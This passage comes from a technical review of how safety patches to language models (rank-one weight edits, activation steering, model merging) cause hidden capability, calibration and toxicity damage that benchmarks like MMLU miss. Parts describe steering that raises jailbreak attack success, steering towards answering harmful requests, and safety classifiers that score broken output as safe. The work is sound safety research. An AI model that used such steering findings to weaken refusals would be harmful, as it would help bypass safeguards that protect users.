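and the new part is q. Any matrix can be broken down into perpendicular input directions, each with a gain that says how much the matrix stretches an input along it. The vector q is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its gain, with signs chosen to agree with the average input μ. Take a matrix that doubles the first number of its input and triples the second, and let μ = (1, −1). Then q = (2, −3). With v = (1, 0), the edit shifts the output for the average input by 5λ in the direction of v. For the input (1, 1) it shifts the output by λ in the opposite direction, so the push is reliable only for inputs that resemble the average. The edit has the same overall size as W when λ = 1, which makes the strength easy to interpret: λ = 0.05, the largest value they tried, changes the matrix by 5% of its size. They edited one matrix per layer, in 6 to 17 layers.

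For methods with an adjustable strength, Perin and colleagues chose the strength that amplified the trait most while the judge still rated the answers at least 70 out of 100 for coherence. To suppress the trait, they reversed the sign and kept everything else the same. They did not use MMLU or GSM8K to choose the strength.

### A collapse that MMLU barely registered

The table gives two of the suppression results. System prompts instructed the models to display the trait, so the unedited scores are high. A lower trait score means a more successful edit. All the methods except activation steering change the weights.

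| Method | Llama: hallucination | MMLU | GSM8K | Qwen: evil | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 97.5 | 68.3% | 77.1% | 69.9 | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Activation steering | 79.1 | 67.2% | 77.3% | 12.8 | 71.6% | 78.3% |
| Steer2Edit | 5.3 | 64.4% | 75.4% | 0.0 | 69.9% | 75.7% |
| Training-free task vector | 1.9 | 68.5% | 78.5% | 0.2 | 71.5% | 77.6% |
| Ordinary task vector | 26.0 | 67.4% | 75.6% | 24.5 | 71.7% | 79.7% |
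| Contrastive weight steering | 3.3 | 64.2% | 0.3% | 0.0 | 70.9% | 15.7% |

Contrastive weight steering almost eliminated Llama's hallucinations on this test, but the model also lost nearly all its ability to solve math word problems. On GSM8K, it went from 1,017 correct answers out of 1,319 to 4. Its MMLU score fell about four points, from 68.26% to 64.21%. Steer2Edit produced almost the same MMLU score with a model that still solved three-quarters of the GSM8K problems, so the MMLU scores alone couldn't show which model had lost this ability.

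The Qwen result is more troubling. GSM8K fell by 63 points, but an engineer who hadn't run that benchmark would probably have called the edit a success. The trait disappeared, MMLU fell by less than a point, and the judge rated the answers 86.6 for coherence, against 89.4 for the unedited model.

These are the worst cases. Perin and colleagues' main comparison covers 60 interventions (five methods, three traits and two models, with each trait both amplified and suppressed). Of these, 48 are weight edits and 12 are steering at run time. GSM8K fell by more than ten points in eight of the 60, all of them weight edits and five of them contrastive weight steering. In three of the eight, MMLU moved by less than a point. In four it fell by between three and just over eight points, and in the last it collapsed too. So MMLU usually fell when GSM8K fell sharply, but a drop of a few points on MMLU did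 not reliably indicate a large loss on GSM8K. Steer2Edit lowered Llama's MMLU by about four to six points in all six settings, while GSM8K never fell by more than 4.3.

Training-free task vectors did well on both GSM8K and MMLU. The largest loss from a single suppression edit was 5.9 points on GSM8K, when the edit suppressed hallucination in Qwen. When Perin and colleagues suppressed all three traits at once in Qwen, the GSM8K loss grew to 8.9 points and MMLU fell by 2.1.

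Combining interventions did far more damage under activation steering. Each of the three steering vectors lowered Qwen's GSM8K score by at most 4.2 points on its own, but applying all three reduced it to 6.2%, while MMLU fell only from 71.8% to 70.6%. In this case, the judge's coherence scores would have revealed the damage, since they fell to 58 on the evil questions and 48 on the hallucination questions.

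Steer2Edit had looked better in its own paper. Sun and colleagues compared it with steering at settings where both preserved general ability about equally, and report 17.2% more safety and 9.8% more truthfulness than the best steering method. They measured general ability as the mean of three tests: GSM8K, CodeMMLU (multiple-choice questions about programming) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday situations). A loss on GSM8K could be hidden by the averaging, although an appendix plots each test separately. The two papers don't contradict each other, since Sun and colleagues got their safety result on Llama-2 and Mistral with settings selected for the behaviour they wanted, while Perin and colleagues reversed the sign of settings selected for the opposite behaviour.

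### Lost arithmetic, broken output or poor tuning

Contrastive weight steering probably did not destroy Qwen's ability to do arithmetic, although the edit against evil left its GSM8K score at 15.7%. When Perin and colleagues added the edit against hallucination to the same model, the score rose to 54.2%, and adding the edit against sycophancy as well raised it to 60.5%. Two edits unrelated to mathematics would be unlikely to restore an ability that the first had erased. It seems likelier that the first edit stopped the model from producing a finished solution and that the others partly cancelled this effect. Llama showed no such recovery, and its score stayed below 2% in every combination that included the edit against hallucination.

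A model that can still do arithmetic may fail GSM8K because it declines to answer, drifts off topic, or gives its result in a format the grading program doesn't recognise. Perin and colleagues' paper includes no sample solutions from the collapsed models and doesn't give its grading rule for GSM8K, so the cause of the failures is unclear. For Llama, the training answers without hallucination probably include many in which the model declines to answer because it lacks the information. An edit that pushes too hard in that direction might stop the model from giving any number at all. This is a guess, but ten published solutions would be enough to check it.

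The choice of steering strength, λ, is the weakest part of the comparison. Perin and colleagues required a coherence score of at least 70 when they chose λ for amplifying a trait, but they did not choose it again after reversing the sign to suppress the trait. The collapsed Llama model scored 65.2, so it would have failed that threshold. A smaller λ might have suppressed hallucination nearly as well without lowering the GSM8K score. Contrastive weight steering was also a rival to their own method, although they used the same selection rule for both.

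The result is therefore poor evidence that contrastive weight steering is inherently harmful. It is much better evidence that MMLU misses damage, because engineers do choose bad steering strengths and the test is supposed to expose them. For someone who needs a written answer, it also matters little whether the model has lost the ability to multiply or just never reaches the answer.

### Merged models and broken text

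Model merging can cause similar trouble without any rank-one edit or steering vector. In *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) merged models to bring them closer to various human preferences. They tested sixteen models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with three methods (task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE combined with TIES), using both interpolation and extrapolation. Merging could make the text degenerate in places even when overall performance appeared to improve. This extends the concern to models much larger than the ones Perin and colleagues edited, and to merges intended for alignment. However, Qing and colleagues describe degeneration as a possible result of merging, not the normal one.

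A nearly right answer is also often useless in tool use, because a model must write the command that calls an outside program in an exact format. *Souper-Model* (2025) found that merging models with TIES and DARE preserved some abilities but caused severe losses in tool use. These merges were meant to improve general performance and were not safety patches, and the paper was promoting a competing method.

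In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) merged two models. One was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with extra fine-tuning on safety data, and the other was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Their method, also called ReasonAny, selects weights by their gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in a weight affects the loss. It takes the 5% of weights with the largest gradients on safety data from the safety task vector, and the 5% with the smallest gradients on reasoning data from the reasoning task vector. It drops any weight in both groups and adds the remaining selected weights at full strength.

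The table compares this method with six others. Like this method, LED selects weights by their gradients. FuseLLM is designed to match the parent models' token probabilities. ARC-Challenge is the harder set of ARC questions, and HarmBench measures how often a model gives harmful answers.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HarmBench (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety parent | 69.4% | 71.7% | 60.9% | 8% |
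| Reasoning parent | 87.2% | 52.5% | 64.8% | 46% |
| Linear interpolation | 50.4% | 57.3% | 60.3% | 31% |
| Task arithmetic | 62.2% | 62.1% | 63.6% | 40% |
| TIES | 0.8% | 23.1% | 21.4% | 2% |
| DARE | 0.5% | 26.0% | 18.0% | 0% |
| FuseLLM | 1.8% | 23.0% | 0.0% | 1% |
| LED | 72.5% | 71.9% | 32.5% | 36% |
| ReasonAny | 86.3% | 72.7% | 64.3% | 8% |
| ReasonAny without the selection of reasoning weights | 0.2% | 55.3% | 58.3% | 8% |

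TIES, DARE and FuseLLM all collapsed on GSM8K, but their MMLU scores also fell to chance, so these three are not evidence that MMLU misses damage. They do reveal a problem with HarmBench, where the broken models scored as safer than the safety parent. Yang and colleagues explain that HarmBench's classifier checks answers for harmful content, and gibberish or an empty reply contains none.

Other rows do support the view that MMLU can mislead. ReasonAny without the selection of reasoning weights solved only two of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, yet it scored higher on MMLU than the reasoning parent and was as safe as the safety parent. Linear interpolation scored between its parents on MMLU but 19 points below the weaker parent on GSM8K. LED matched the safety parent on MMLU but lost nearly half of its ARC-Challenge score, so even another multiple-choice test can show a large loss that MMLU misses.

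There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Yang and colleagues also merged the reasoning model with a medical model, and for five of the six competing methods, the GSM8K scores in the two experiments match to two decimal places. Two different merges are unlikely to produce identical scores for so many methods, so at least one set is probably a copying error. They also tuned their own method but ran the others at fixed settings, with DARE deleting 90% of each task vector.

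The collapse may also be peculiar to this pair of models. At 7 billion parameters, the perplexity of the text was about 2,400 for the TIES merge and 506,000 for DARE, compared with 9 for the safety parent. At 14 billion, every merge was below 7. DeepSeek built its 7-billion reasoning model on a version of Qwen that had already had long extra training in mathematics, and its 14-billion model on the general version, so the smaller parents probably differed much more from each other than the larger ones did. Low perplexity did not guarantee correct answers, however. At 14 billion, linear interpolation and FuseLLM scored only 50.6% and 52.5% on GSM8K, while the reasoning parent scored 86.4%.

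### Whether a second test would have been enough

Defenders of the usual evaluations can reply that there is an easy remedy: adding one test that makes the model write, such as GSM8K, will make the collapses obvious. Many papers on patches already include such a test, and Djuhera and colleagues used GSM8K to find the damage from RESTA when they retested it.

The reply is right about the most dramatic failures. A model that can't finish an answer will fail almost any test that requires one, and GSM8K takes little compute to run. Earlier results from tests that don't require a full answer therefore deserve more doubt. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested their rank-one patch almost entirely with multiple-choice questions, so they could have missed a collapse like Llama's, although nothing in their results suggests one.

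The reply fails as a general defence because some damage doesn't lower scores on either MMLU or GSM8K. When Perin and colleagues used their method to suppress all three traits in Llama, its MMLU score rose by 0.1 points and its GSM8K score by 2.1, but the judge's coherence score on the sycophancy questions fell from 89.5 to 61.1. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues left out the step that selects safety weights, the merged model scored 71.7% on MMLU and 86.1% on GSM8K, close to the better parent on each. On HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write working programs, it scored 31.3%, while its parents scored 50.6% and 76.6%.

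GSM8K cannot replace MMLU. When Steer2Edit was used to suppress evil in Llama, the GSM8K score stayed at 77.1%, but MMLU fell by 4.6 points. GSM8K is also a poor way to find the local degeneration that Qing and colleagues describe, because a solution with a garbled paragraph in the middle can still end in the right number.

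## The case that damage depends on strength and design

A third view of side effects is that most damage comes from applying a patch too strongly or choosing its direction badly. Perin and colleagues, for example, may have caused Llama's collapse on GSM8K simply by setting the strength too high. A direction can be badly chosen if it is built from harmless prompts that differ from the harmful ones in topic as well as in harmfulness. Researchers who hold this view accept that patches can do real harm and that MMLU can miss it, but they expect better construction to remove most of the damage.

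If damage depends on a patch's strength and design, it should shrink quickly as the strength falls, and a well-designed patch should do less damage than a crude one with the same intended effect. Most of the evidence comes from activation steering, where an engineer can change the strength and rerun the tests without building a new model. There is less evidence from weight edits, and it gives less support to elaborate designs.

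### How fast damage grows with strength

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. None of these traits concerns harmful requests, but the model became more willing to answer such requests. Averaged over the three vectors, attack success on plain harmful prompts rose by 0.4 points at a steering strength (λ) of 0.5, 8.0 points at 1 and 24.4 points at 1.5.

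A threshold would explain such a steep rise. A model starts its answer with a refusal as long as a word like "Sorry" is more likely than a word like "Here". A small push can narrow the gap without changing any answers, and a slightly larger one can then change many at once. A test at one strength is therefore a poor guide to results at a slightly higher one. Weight edits can behave similarly. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Gemma's instruction-following score collapsed as λ rose.

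### Weighing a push by the directions it disturbs

Lowering λ also weakens the intended effect, so an engineer would want the push that does the least damage at a given strength. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called COAST for finding it.

They scale the original activation h and the target direction d to length 1. The steered activation x must also have length 1, and its cosine with d must equal a chosen value a:

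‖x‖ = 1 and dᵀx = a

In three dimensions, the points that meet both conditions form a circle. A real model has thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room for choice.

To choose among these points, Nguyen and colleagues consider every other direction f that represents something meaningful to the model. Steering changes the activation's component along f by fᵀ(x − h). They square this change and average it over all such directions, which gives the collateral damage

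(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

where Σ is the average of ffᵀ. Nobody has a complete list of meaningful directions, so in practice they run ordinary text through the model and average hhᵀ over its tokens. This gives a high weight to directions that ordinary text uses heavily. The algorithm starts from the point that a plain rotation of h towards d would reach. It then moves step by step towards lower damage without breaking either condition, and finally restores the activation's original length.

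Plain distance treats all directions alike, so the nearest point can cause more collateral damage than a more distant one. Let d = (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 1, 0) and the target cosine with d be a = 0.6. The shortest move from h that reaches this target ends at x = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose that ordinary text relies on the direction f = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which overlaps with d. The shortest move raises the component along f from 0 to 0.36. A longer move, to (0.6, 0.64, −0.48), also reaches the target but changes the component along f by only −0.024. If Σ gives f a weight of 1 and h's own direction a weight of 0.1, the longer move reduces the collateral damage from 0.134 to 0.014, although it increases the distance from 0.63 to 0.85.

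Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering models towards answering harmful requests, the opposite of what a safety patch does. They measured accuracy on six benchmarks, each shortened to 100 questions. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the correlation between collateral damage and accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on all six. However, the data points came from running COAST and ordinary vector addition at different strengths. Almost any measure of the size of the change, including plain distance, grows with strength, so the correlation alone can't show that Σ improves the measure.

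Comparing COAST with plain rotation isolates the effect of Σ, which was small. Averaged over a range of strengths on four models, COAST changed attack success by −0.7 to +2.1 points and mean accuracy by −0.3 to +0.3 points relative to plain rotation. It raised the GSM8K score on every model, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. COAST was up to 20 points more accurate than ordinary vector addition at the same attack success. Plain rotation did nearly as well, so most of that advantage probably came from keeping the activation's length fixed.

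These results concern steering only. COAST runs a new search for each activation, which no fixed change to the weights can reproduce. An engineer could still use the formula to score a weight edit by replacing x − h with ΔWh, but the correlation with accuracy might not hold for weight edits. Key-orthogonal projection applies a related idea to weights.

### Choosing the strength under a limit

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, searched for the steering strength that changed behaviour the most within a fixed limit on capability loss. Raj steered seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, in both directions in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, for 56 cases in total.

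For each behaviour, Raj first chose the layer where steering had the greatest effect, without looking at capability. Raj then tried four strengths in each direction and measured the change in accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. A strength passed only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval stayed within the limit on all three tests. For example, a measured loss of 0.8 points with a lower end of −2.1 would fail a 1-point limit but pass a 3-point one. Of the strengths that passed, Raj chose the one that changed the behaviour most. Zero was always an option, so the search could end with no steering.

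Raj then kept the layer and strength fixed and repeated the tests on new questions. To succeed, a setting had to change the behaviour by clearly more than zero and stay within the same capability limit, again judged by the lower end of the interval. Raj did not retry settings that failed.

| Allowed loss | Cases where the search chose to steer | Settings that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
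| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, so the capability limit caused nearly all the failures. Some of these settings may have done no harm. Suppose steering changes 8% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half for the better and half for the worse. Accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval for the change in accuracy extends more than a point below zero, so the setting fails. Raj acknowledges this problem with the strictest limit. Choosing the strongest setting that passes also favours settings that passed by luck, which is a good reason to test the chosen setting on new questions.

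Raj used matched controls to test whether the chosen direction changed the behaviour or whether any disturbance would have. One control replaced each steering vector with random vectors of the same length, and another rebuilt it from the same examples with their labels randomly swapped. The third used random vectors scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. The real vectors shifted the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 points on average, while all three controls had almost no effect. A badly chosen direction can therefore disturb unrelated predictions as much as a well-chosen one, with almost no benefit.

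The limit protected only the tests that Raj included in it. At the 3-point settings, GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average, more than three times the loss allowed on the protected tests. That average is based on only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, and the increase closely followed the size of the push relative to the activations (rank correlation 0.82). Raj's results therefore support both the third view on strength and the complaint that multiple-choice tests miss damage.

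The intended effect didn't always carry over to written answers either. Settings that increased refusal on two-option questions slightly lowered it in free text, from 2.62 without steering to 2.51 on a 4-point scale. All of these findings concern steering rather than changes to the weights. Raj added the vector only from the start of the answer onward, and a fixed change to the weights can't be limited in that way.

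### Removing the safety cost from a vector

Li and Kasneci tried to repair the vectors that had made models easier to attack. They call their method CAST, for "Constrained Ablation for Safe STeering". This report calls it "constrained ablation" because an unrelated method, conditional activation steering, is also abbreviated CAST.

The method removes one direction r, of length 1, from the steering vector v:

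v* = v − r(rᵀv)

and then stretches v* to the original length of v. An optimiser learns r. Its main aim is to keep words typical of refusals at least as likely on harmful prompts as they are without steering. It must also satisfy two constraints. On prompts about the target trait, the model's predictions must stay close to those under the original vector, and on harmless prompts, refusal must not become more likely. Whenever the current r violates a constraint, the optimiser gives that constraint more weight.

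The table gives attack success at λ = 1, averaged over the three traits and seven kinds of attack. It includes a simpler repair that removes the usual refusal direction, the kind of direction that Han and Takahashi amplified.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
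| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The repaired vectors kept 88% of the original vectors' intended effect on Qwen2.5-14B and slightly over 100% on the other two models. They also worked against three kinds of attack not used in the optimisation. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, false refusals were at most 3.2 points more common than without steering. The repair was less effective at higher steering strength. For Llama's corrigibility vector at λ = 1.5, one type of attack still succeeded 12.5 points more often than without steering, compared with 47.2 points more often with the original vector.

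Li and Kasneci's success with constrained ablation shows that a vector with a similar effect and much less damage to safety exists, which is what the third view requires. It doesn't establish their stronger conclusion that the damage comes from a separable part of the original vector. Removing a single direction and then rescaling can turn v into any vector of the same length that lies within 90° of it. If v = (1, 1), the result can point along (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on which direction is removed. Constrained ablation is therefore fairly free to search for a better vector, whether or not the original contained a distinct harmful part. Removing more directions makes no additional vectors reachable, which may be why removing two, four or eight brought no better balance.

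A smaller experiment on Qwen2.5-7B gives better evidence for a shared harmful part. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions they had learned for the three traits and removed the average from a sycophancy vector. Steering with the vector then raised attack success by 4.7 points instead of 10.6, and still had its intended effect. Removing a direction learned for sycophancy itself worked better, lowering attack success to 5.5 points below the level without steering.

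False refusals rose by 13.2 points when Li and Kasneci dropped the constraint on harmless prompts for Llama's corrigibility vector, and by 50.4 points when they dropped both constraints. The repair did not protect abilities outside its aim and constraints. The original vectors had lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 3.3 to 6.8 points, and the repaired ones lowered it by 3.9 to 7.2. On Qwen2.5-7B, a repaired self-awareness vector with its sign reversed lowered the IFEval score by 4.6 points, whereas the original had raised it by 0.6.

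Li and Kasneci used steering in all of these experiments. But they added a constant vector at every token, which an engineer could store in the model as a bias. Their results are therefore also direct evidence about this kind of weight edit, though not about rank-one edits or merges.

### Predicting side effects in advance

If damage depends on design, an engineer might identify which directions cause damage before using them. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction that an engineer can use for steering. Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and counted how many other features changed noticeably in a later layer.

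Duan then predicted these counts from properties that can be measured without steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to others, how often it is active alongside them, and how strongly it points at particular output words. On features left out when fitting the predictor, the rank correlation between predicted and actual counts was 0.63 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.61 for Pythia-70M, 0.56 for GPT-2 small and 0.38 for Gemma-2-2B.

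Choosing features by their predicted side effects helped less reliably. In Llama, the features predicted to have the fewest side effects disturbed 26% fewer other features, per unit of effect on the output, than those predicted to have the most. The reduction was 13% in GPT-2 and 4% in Gemma, and in Pythia the difference could have been chance. The best single predictor also differed between models, so an engineer would have to refit the method for each one. Duan didn't test for lost abilities, and disturbed features are only a stand-in for them.

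Billa (2026) used a simpler predictor, called linear accuracy, in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*. To measure it, Billa applied the model's final output matrix to activations from an earlier layer and checked how often the top word was already the right answer. Billa then compared linear accuracy with the results of steering on 24 simple contrasts, such as Europe against Asia or metal against wood. Across five models, the rank correlation between peak linear accuracy and the intended effect of steering was 0.86 to 0.91.

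Linear accuracy predicted clean steering less well. Billa measured how clean the steering was by dividing the intended effect by the collateral damage, which was the change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. Linear accuracy correlated with this ratio at 0.63 to 0.65 across three models. These correlations may overstate how well it predicts damage. The intended effect is the ratio's numerator, so anything that predicts the effect will tend to predict the ratio too, even if it doesn't predict damage.

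The length of the steering vector was the best predictor of damage alone, with a correlation of 0.96 on Gemma-2-2B. Strength therefore seems to matter most, although direction still made a difference. The vector for mammals against birds was 58 long and raised the probability of the target answer by 13 points. The vector for metal against wood was 133 long and raised it by 17 points, but did about six times as much collateral damage.

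The angle between two steering vectors was a much weaker predictor. Raj steered one behaviour while measuring another and found a rank correlation of 0.29 between the cosine of the two vectors and the change in the second behaviour. When the signs of both quantities were ignored, the correlation was close to zero. A small angle between a safety vector and, for example, a sycophancy vector would therefore be only weak evidence that applying the first would change sycophancy. All three attempts at prediction concern steering, and Duan steered only the last token of each text.

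### Elaborate merges that bring little

Evidence from model merging casts more doubt on the claim about design. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested six merging methods on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. For each model, they collected twelve publicly available fine-tuned versions, merged random groups of two to twelve, and ran sixteen benchmarks. Merging edits a model's weights, but the aim here was to improve general performance, not safety.

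Task arithmetic, TIES and Model Stock work with weights directly. Model Stock moves the model less far towards the average of the fine-tuned versions when those versions differ more. The other three methods first break each matrix of weight changes into its main directions. TSV-Merge keeps the strongest directions from each model and makes them perpendicular to one another, Iso-C gives all directions equal size, and Subspace Boosting enlarges the weaker ones. Hitit and colleagues combined Subspace Boosting with both task arithmetic and TIES. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the unmerged base model, in points.

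| Method | Two models merged | Twelve models merged |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +1.02 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | +1.07 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.36 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −5.36 |

Task arithmetic is the oldest and simplest of these methods, and none of the others clearly beat it when merging twelve models. The two-model column matters more for safety, since a safety merge usually combines one specialist with one safe model. In that column, the best method gained a tenth of a point and three lost noticeable accuracy.

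This result may be too pessimistic about safety patches. The elaborate methods assume that each model has a distinct role. That assumption fits a medical model and a safe instruct model better than it fits twelve versions picked from the internet. SafeMERGE, a selective merge, also avoided RESTA's large losses on GSM8K. However, all sixteen benchmarks are multiple choice, so they could have missed the failures in written answers that Perin and colleagues found.

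Strength explains part of the pattern. TSV-Merge and Iso-C typically moved the weights a distance of 100 to 300 or more from the base model, compared with less than 50 for the other methods. Hitit and colleagues report that larger distances went with larger losses. But task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting stayed close to the base model and still lost 4.5 points when merging two models. Distance is an incomplete measure for weights, as it is for activations, because it doesn't account for which directions the change disturbs.

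## Calibration

A patch can leave a model's accuracy unchanged but make it assign far too much probability to its wrong answers. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends only on which option gets the highest probability. Suppose a patch moves the probabilities of four options from 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%. The model still picks the same option and gets the same score. But a hospital that has a doctor check every answer below 80% confidence would have checked this one before the patch but not after it.

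### Expected calibration error

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions at 80% confidence, of which 80 should be correct. They measure departures from this ideal with expected calibration error (ECE). The calculation sorts n answers into groups by confidence, for example all those between 80% and 90%. It then compares each group's average confidence, confₘ, with the share of its answers that are right, accₘ:

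ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, all at 90% confidence, and 40 are right. They all fall into one group, so the ECE is |0.40 − 0.90| = 0.50. Now suppose it gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 50 at 60%, of which 20 are right. The first group has no gap and the second has a gap of 0.20, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10.

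A model can have a low ECE without being useful. For example, a model that guesses on a four-option test and gives every answer 25% confidence has an ECE near zero. If a model is overconfident in every group, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy and ECE gives the average confidence. Otherwise, the sum is an upper limit on the average confidence.

### How instruction tuning inflates confidence

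The fullest evidence on weight arithmetic and calibration comes from Tiancheng Hu, Benjamin Minixhofer and Nigel Collier in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. They first compared base models with their instruct versions on MMLU-Pro:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruct | ECE, base | ECE, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
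| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy rose or fell by at most three points, while expected calibration error (ECE) increased by a factor of roughly six to 27. The size of the increase seems to depend on how the developer trained the model. Hu and colleagues separately tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on the same benchmark. Its ECE rose about threefold, from 0.059 to 0.191, and its accuracy improved by five points.

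Hu and colleagues attribute the calibration error to inflated confidence. On GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% after instruction tuning, while their accuracy changed little. The 12-billion-parameter instruct model's GPQA results fit this account, since its accuracy of 33.6% and ECE of 0.597 add up to an average confidence of about 93%.

The training objective is a likely cause. A base model's loss is lowest, on average, when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Training on human preferences instead rewards whichever answer scores best, which pushes the model to put nearly all its probability on that answer. The scoring can also favour certainty directly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models, the networks that score answers during this training, give higher scores to answers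 that state high confidence, whatever their quality. One reward model examined in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gave plain answers a score of 4.0 and hedged ones −1.9.

### Merging back towards the base model

If moving from base to instruct weights damages calibration, moving partway back may repair it. Hu and colleagues merged the two sets of weights, mainly with SLERP, and got similar results with linear interpolation and with DARE combined with TIES. The table gives the SLERP results for Llama-3.1-8B. BBH is a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, and MATH here means the hardest level of a competition mathematics test.

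| λ | BBH accuracy | BBH ECE | GPQA accuracy | GPQA ECE | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 46.5% | 0.025 | 31.5% | 0.058 | 32.7% | 0.059 | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 0.036 | 31.1% | 0.075 | 36.5% | 0.049 | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| 0.7 | 50.5% | 0.058 | 33.0% | 0.065 | 37.5% | 0.054 | 28.8% | 13.0% |
| 0.9 | 51.0% | 0.074 | 32.4% | 0.080 | 37.7% | 0.064 | 39.2% | 15.3% |
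| 1 (instruct) | 50.7% | 0.198 | 29.1% | 0.320 | 37.7% | 0.191 | 73.0% | 19.9% |

On the three multiple-choice tests, the merge at λ = 0.9 is at least as accurate as the instruct model and removes between 72% and 96% of the added calibration error. Hu and colleagues highlight its BBH result in their main text. They report only in an appendix that the same merge loses almost half of the instruct model's IFEval score and about a quarter of its MATH score.

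The trade-off was milder for Gemma-3-12B. At λ = 0.9 it kept nearly all of its IFEval score (76.2%, against 77.1% for the instruct model) and its MATH score (55.1% against 55.8%), while ECE on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.533 to 0.430. Both the gains and the losses were larger at λ = 0.4. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 4.4 points above the instruct model's and ECE fell to 0.219, but IFEval dropped to 40.7% and MATH to 38.8%. Hu and colleagues describe such merges as better than both parents, which is true of accuracy and calibration on a multiple-choice test but not of instruction following.

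Some of the IFEval figures may reflect the test set-up as well as the weights. At λ = 0.6, the linear and SLERP merges of Qwen2.5-7B scored within about half a point of each other on BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MATH, but they scored 32.7% and 53.4% respectively on IFEval. Two nearly identical models should not differ by 20 points, and a change in how the software formatted the prompts could explain the gap. The same problem might have exaggerated Llama's loss, though its lower MATH score suggests that some of the loss is real.

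Moving back towards the base model also made the output more varied. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer tends to repeat it, and NoveltyBench measures this by counting the distinct ideas in a model's answers to open-ended prompts. Gemma-3-12B's instruct version gave more useful but more repetitive answers than the base version, while some merges gave answers that were both useful and varied. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers in a group of people, the best merge scored 20.4, against 18.2 for the instruct model and 7.7 for the base.

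### The cost in toxicity

Interpolating towards a base model removes safety training along with overconfidence. Hu and colleagues tested this on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, but not on Llama. They used ToxiGen, a test of toxic output on which higher scores are safer. The table shows those scores alongside ECE on MMLU-Pro, taken from the SLERP merges.

| λ | Gemma: ToxiGen | Gemma: ECE | Qwen: ToxiGen | Qwen: ECE |
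|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 0.024 | 60.3 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 0.265 | 58.5 | 0.148 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 0.352 | 58.3 | 0.192 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 0.430 | 58.1 | 0.277 |
| 1 (instruct) | 86.4 | 0.533 | 82.8 | 0.451 |

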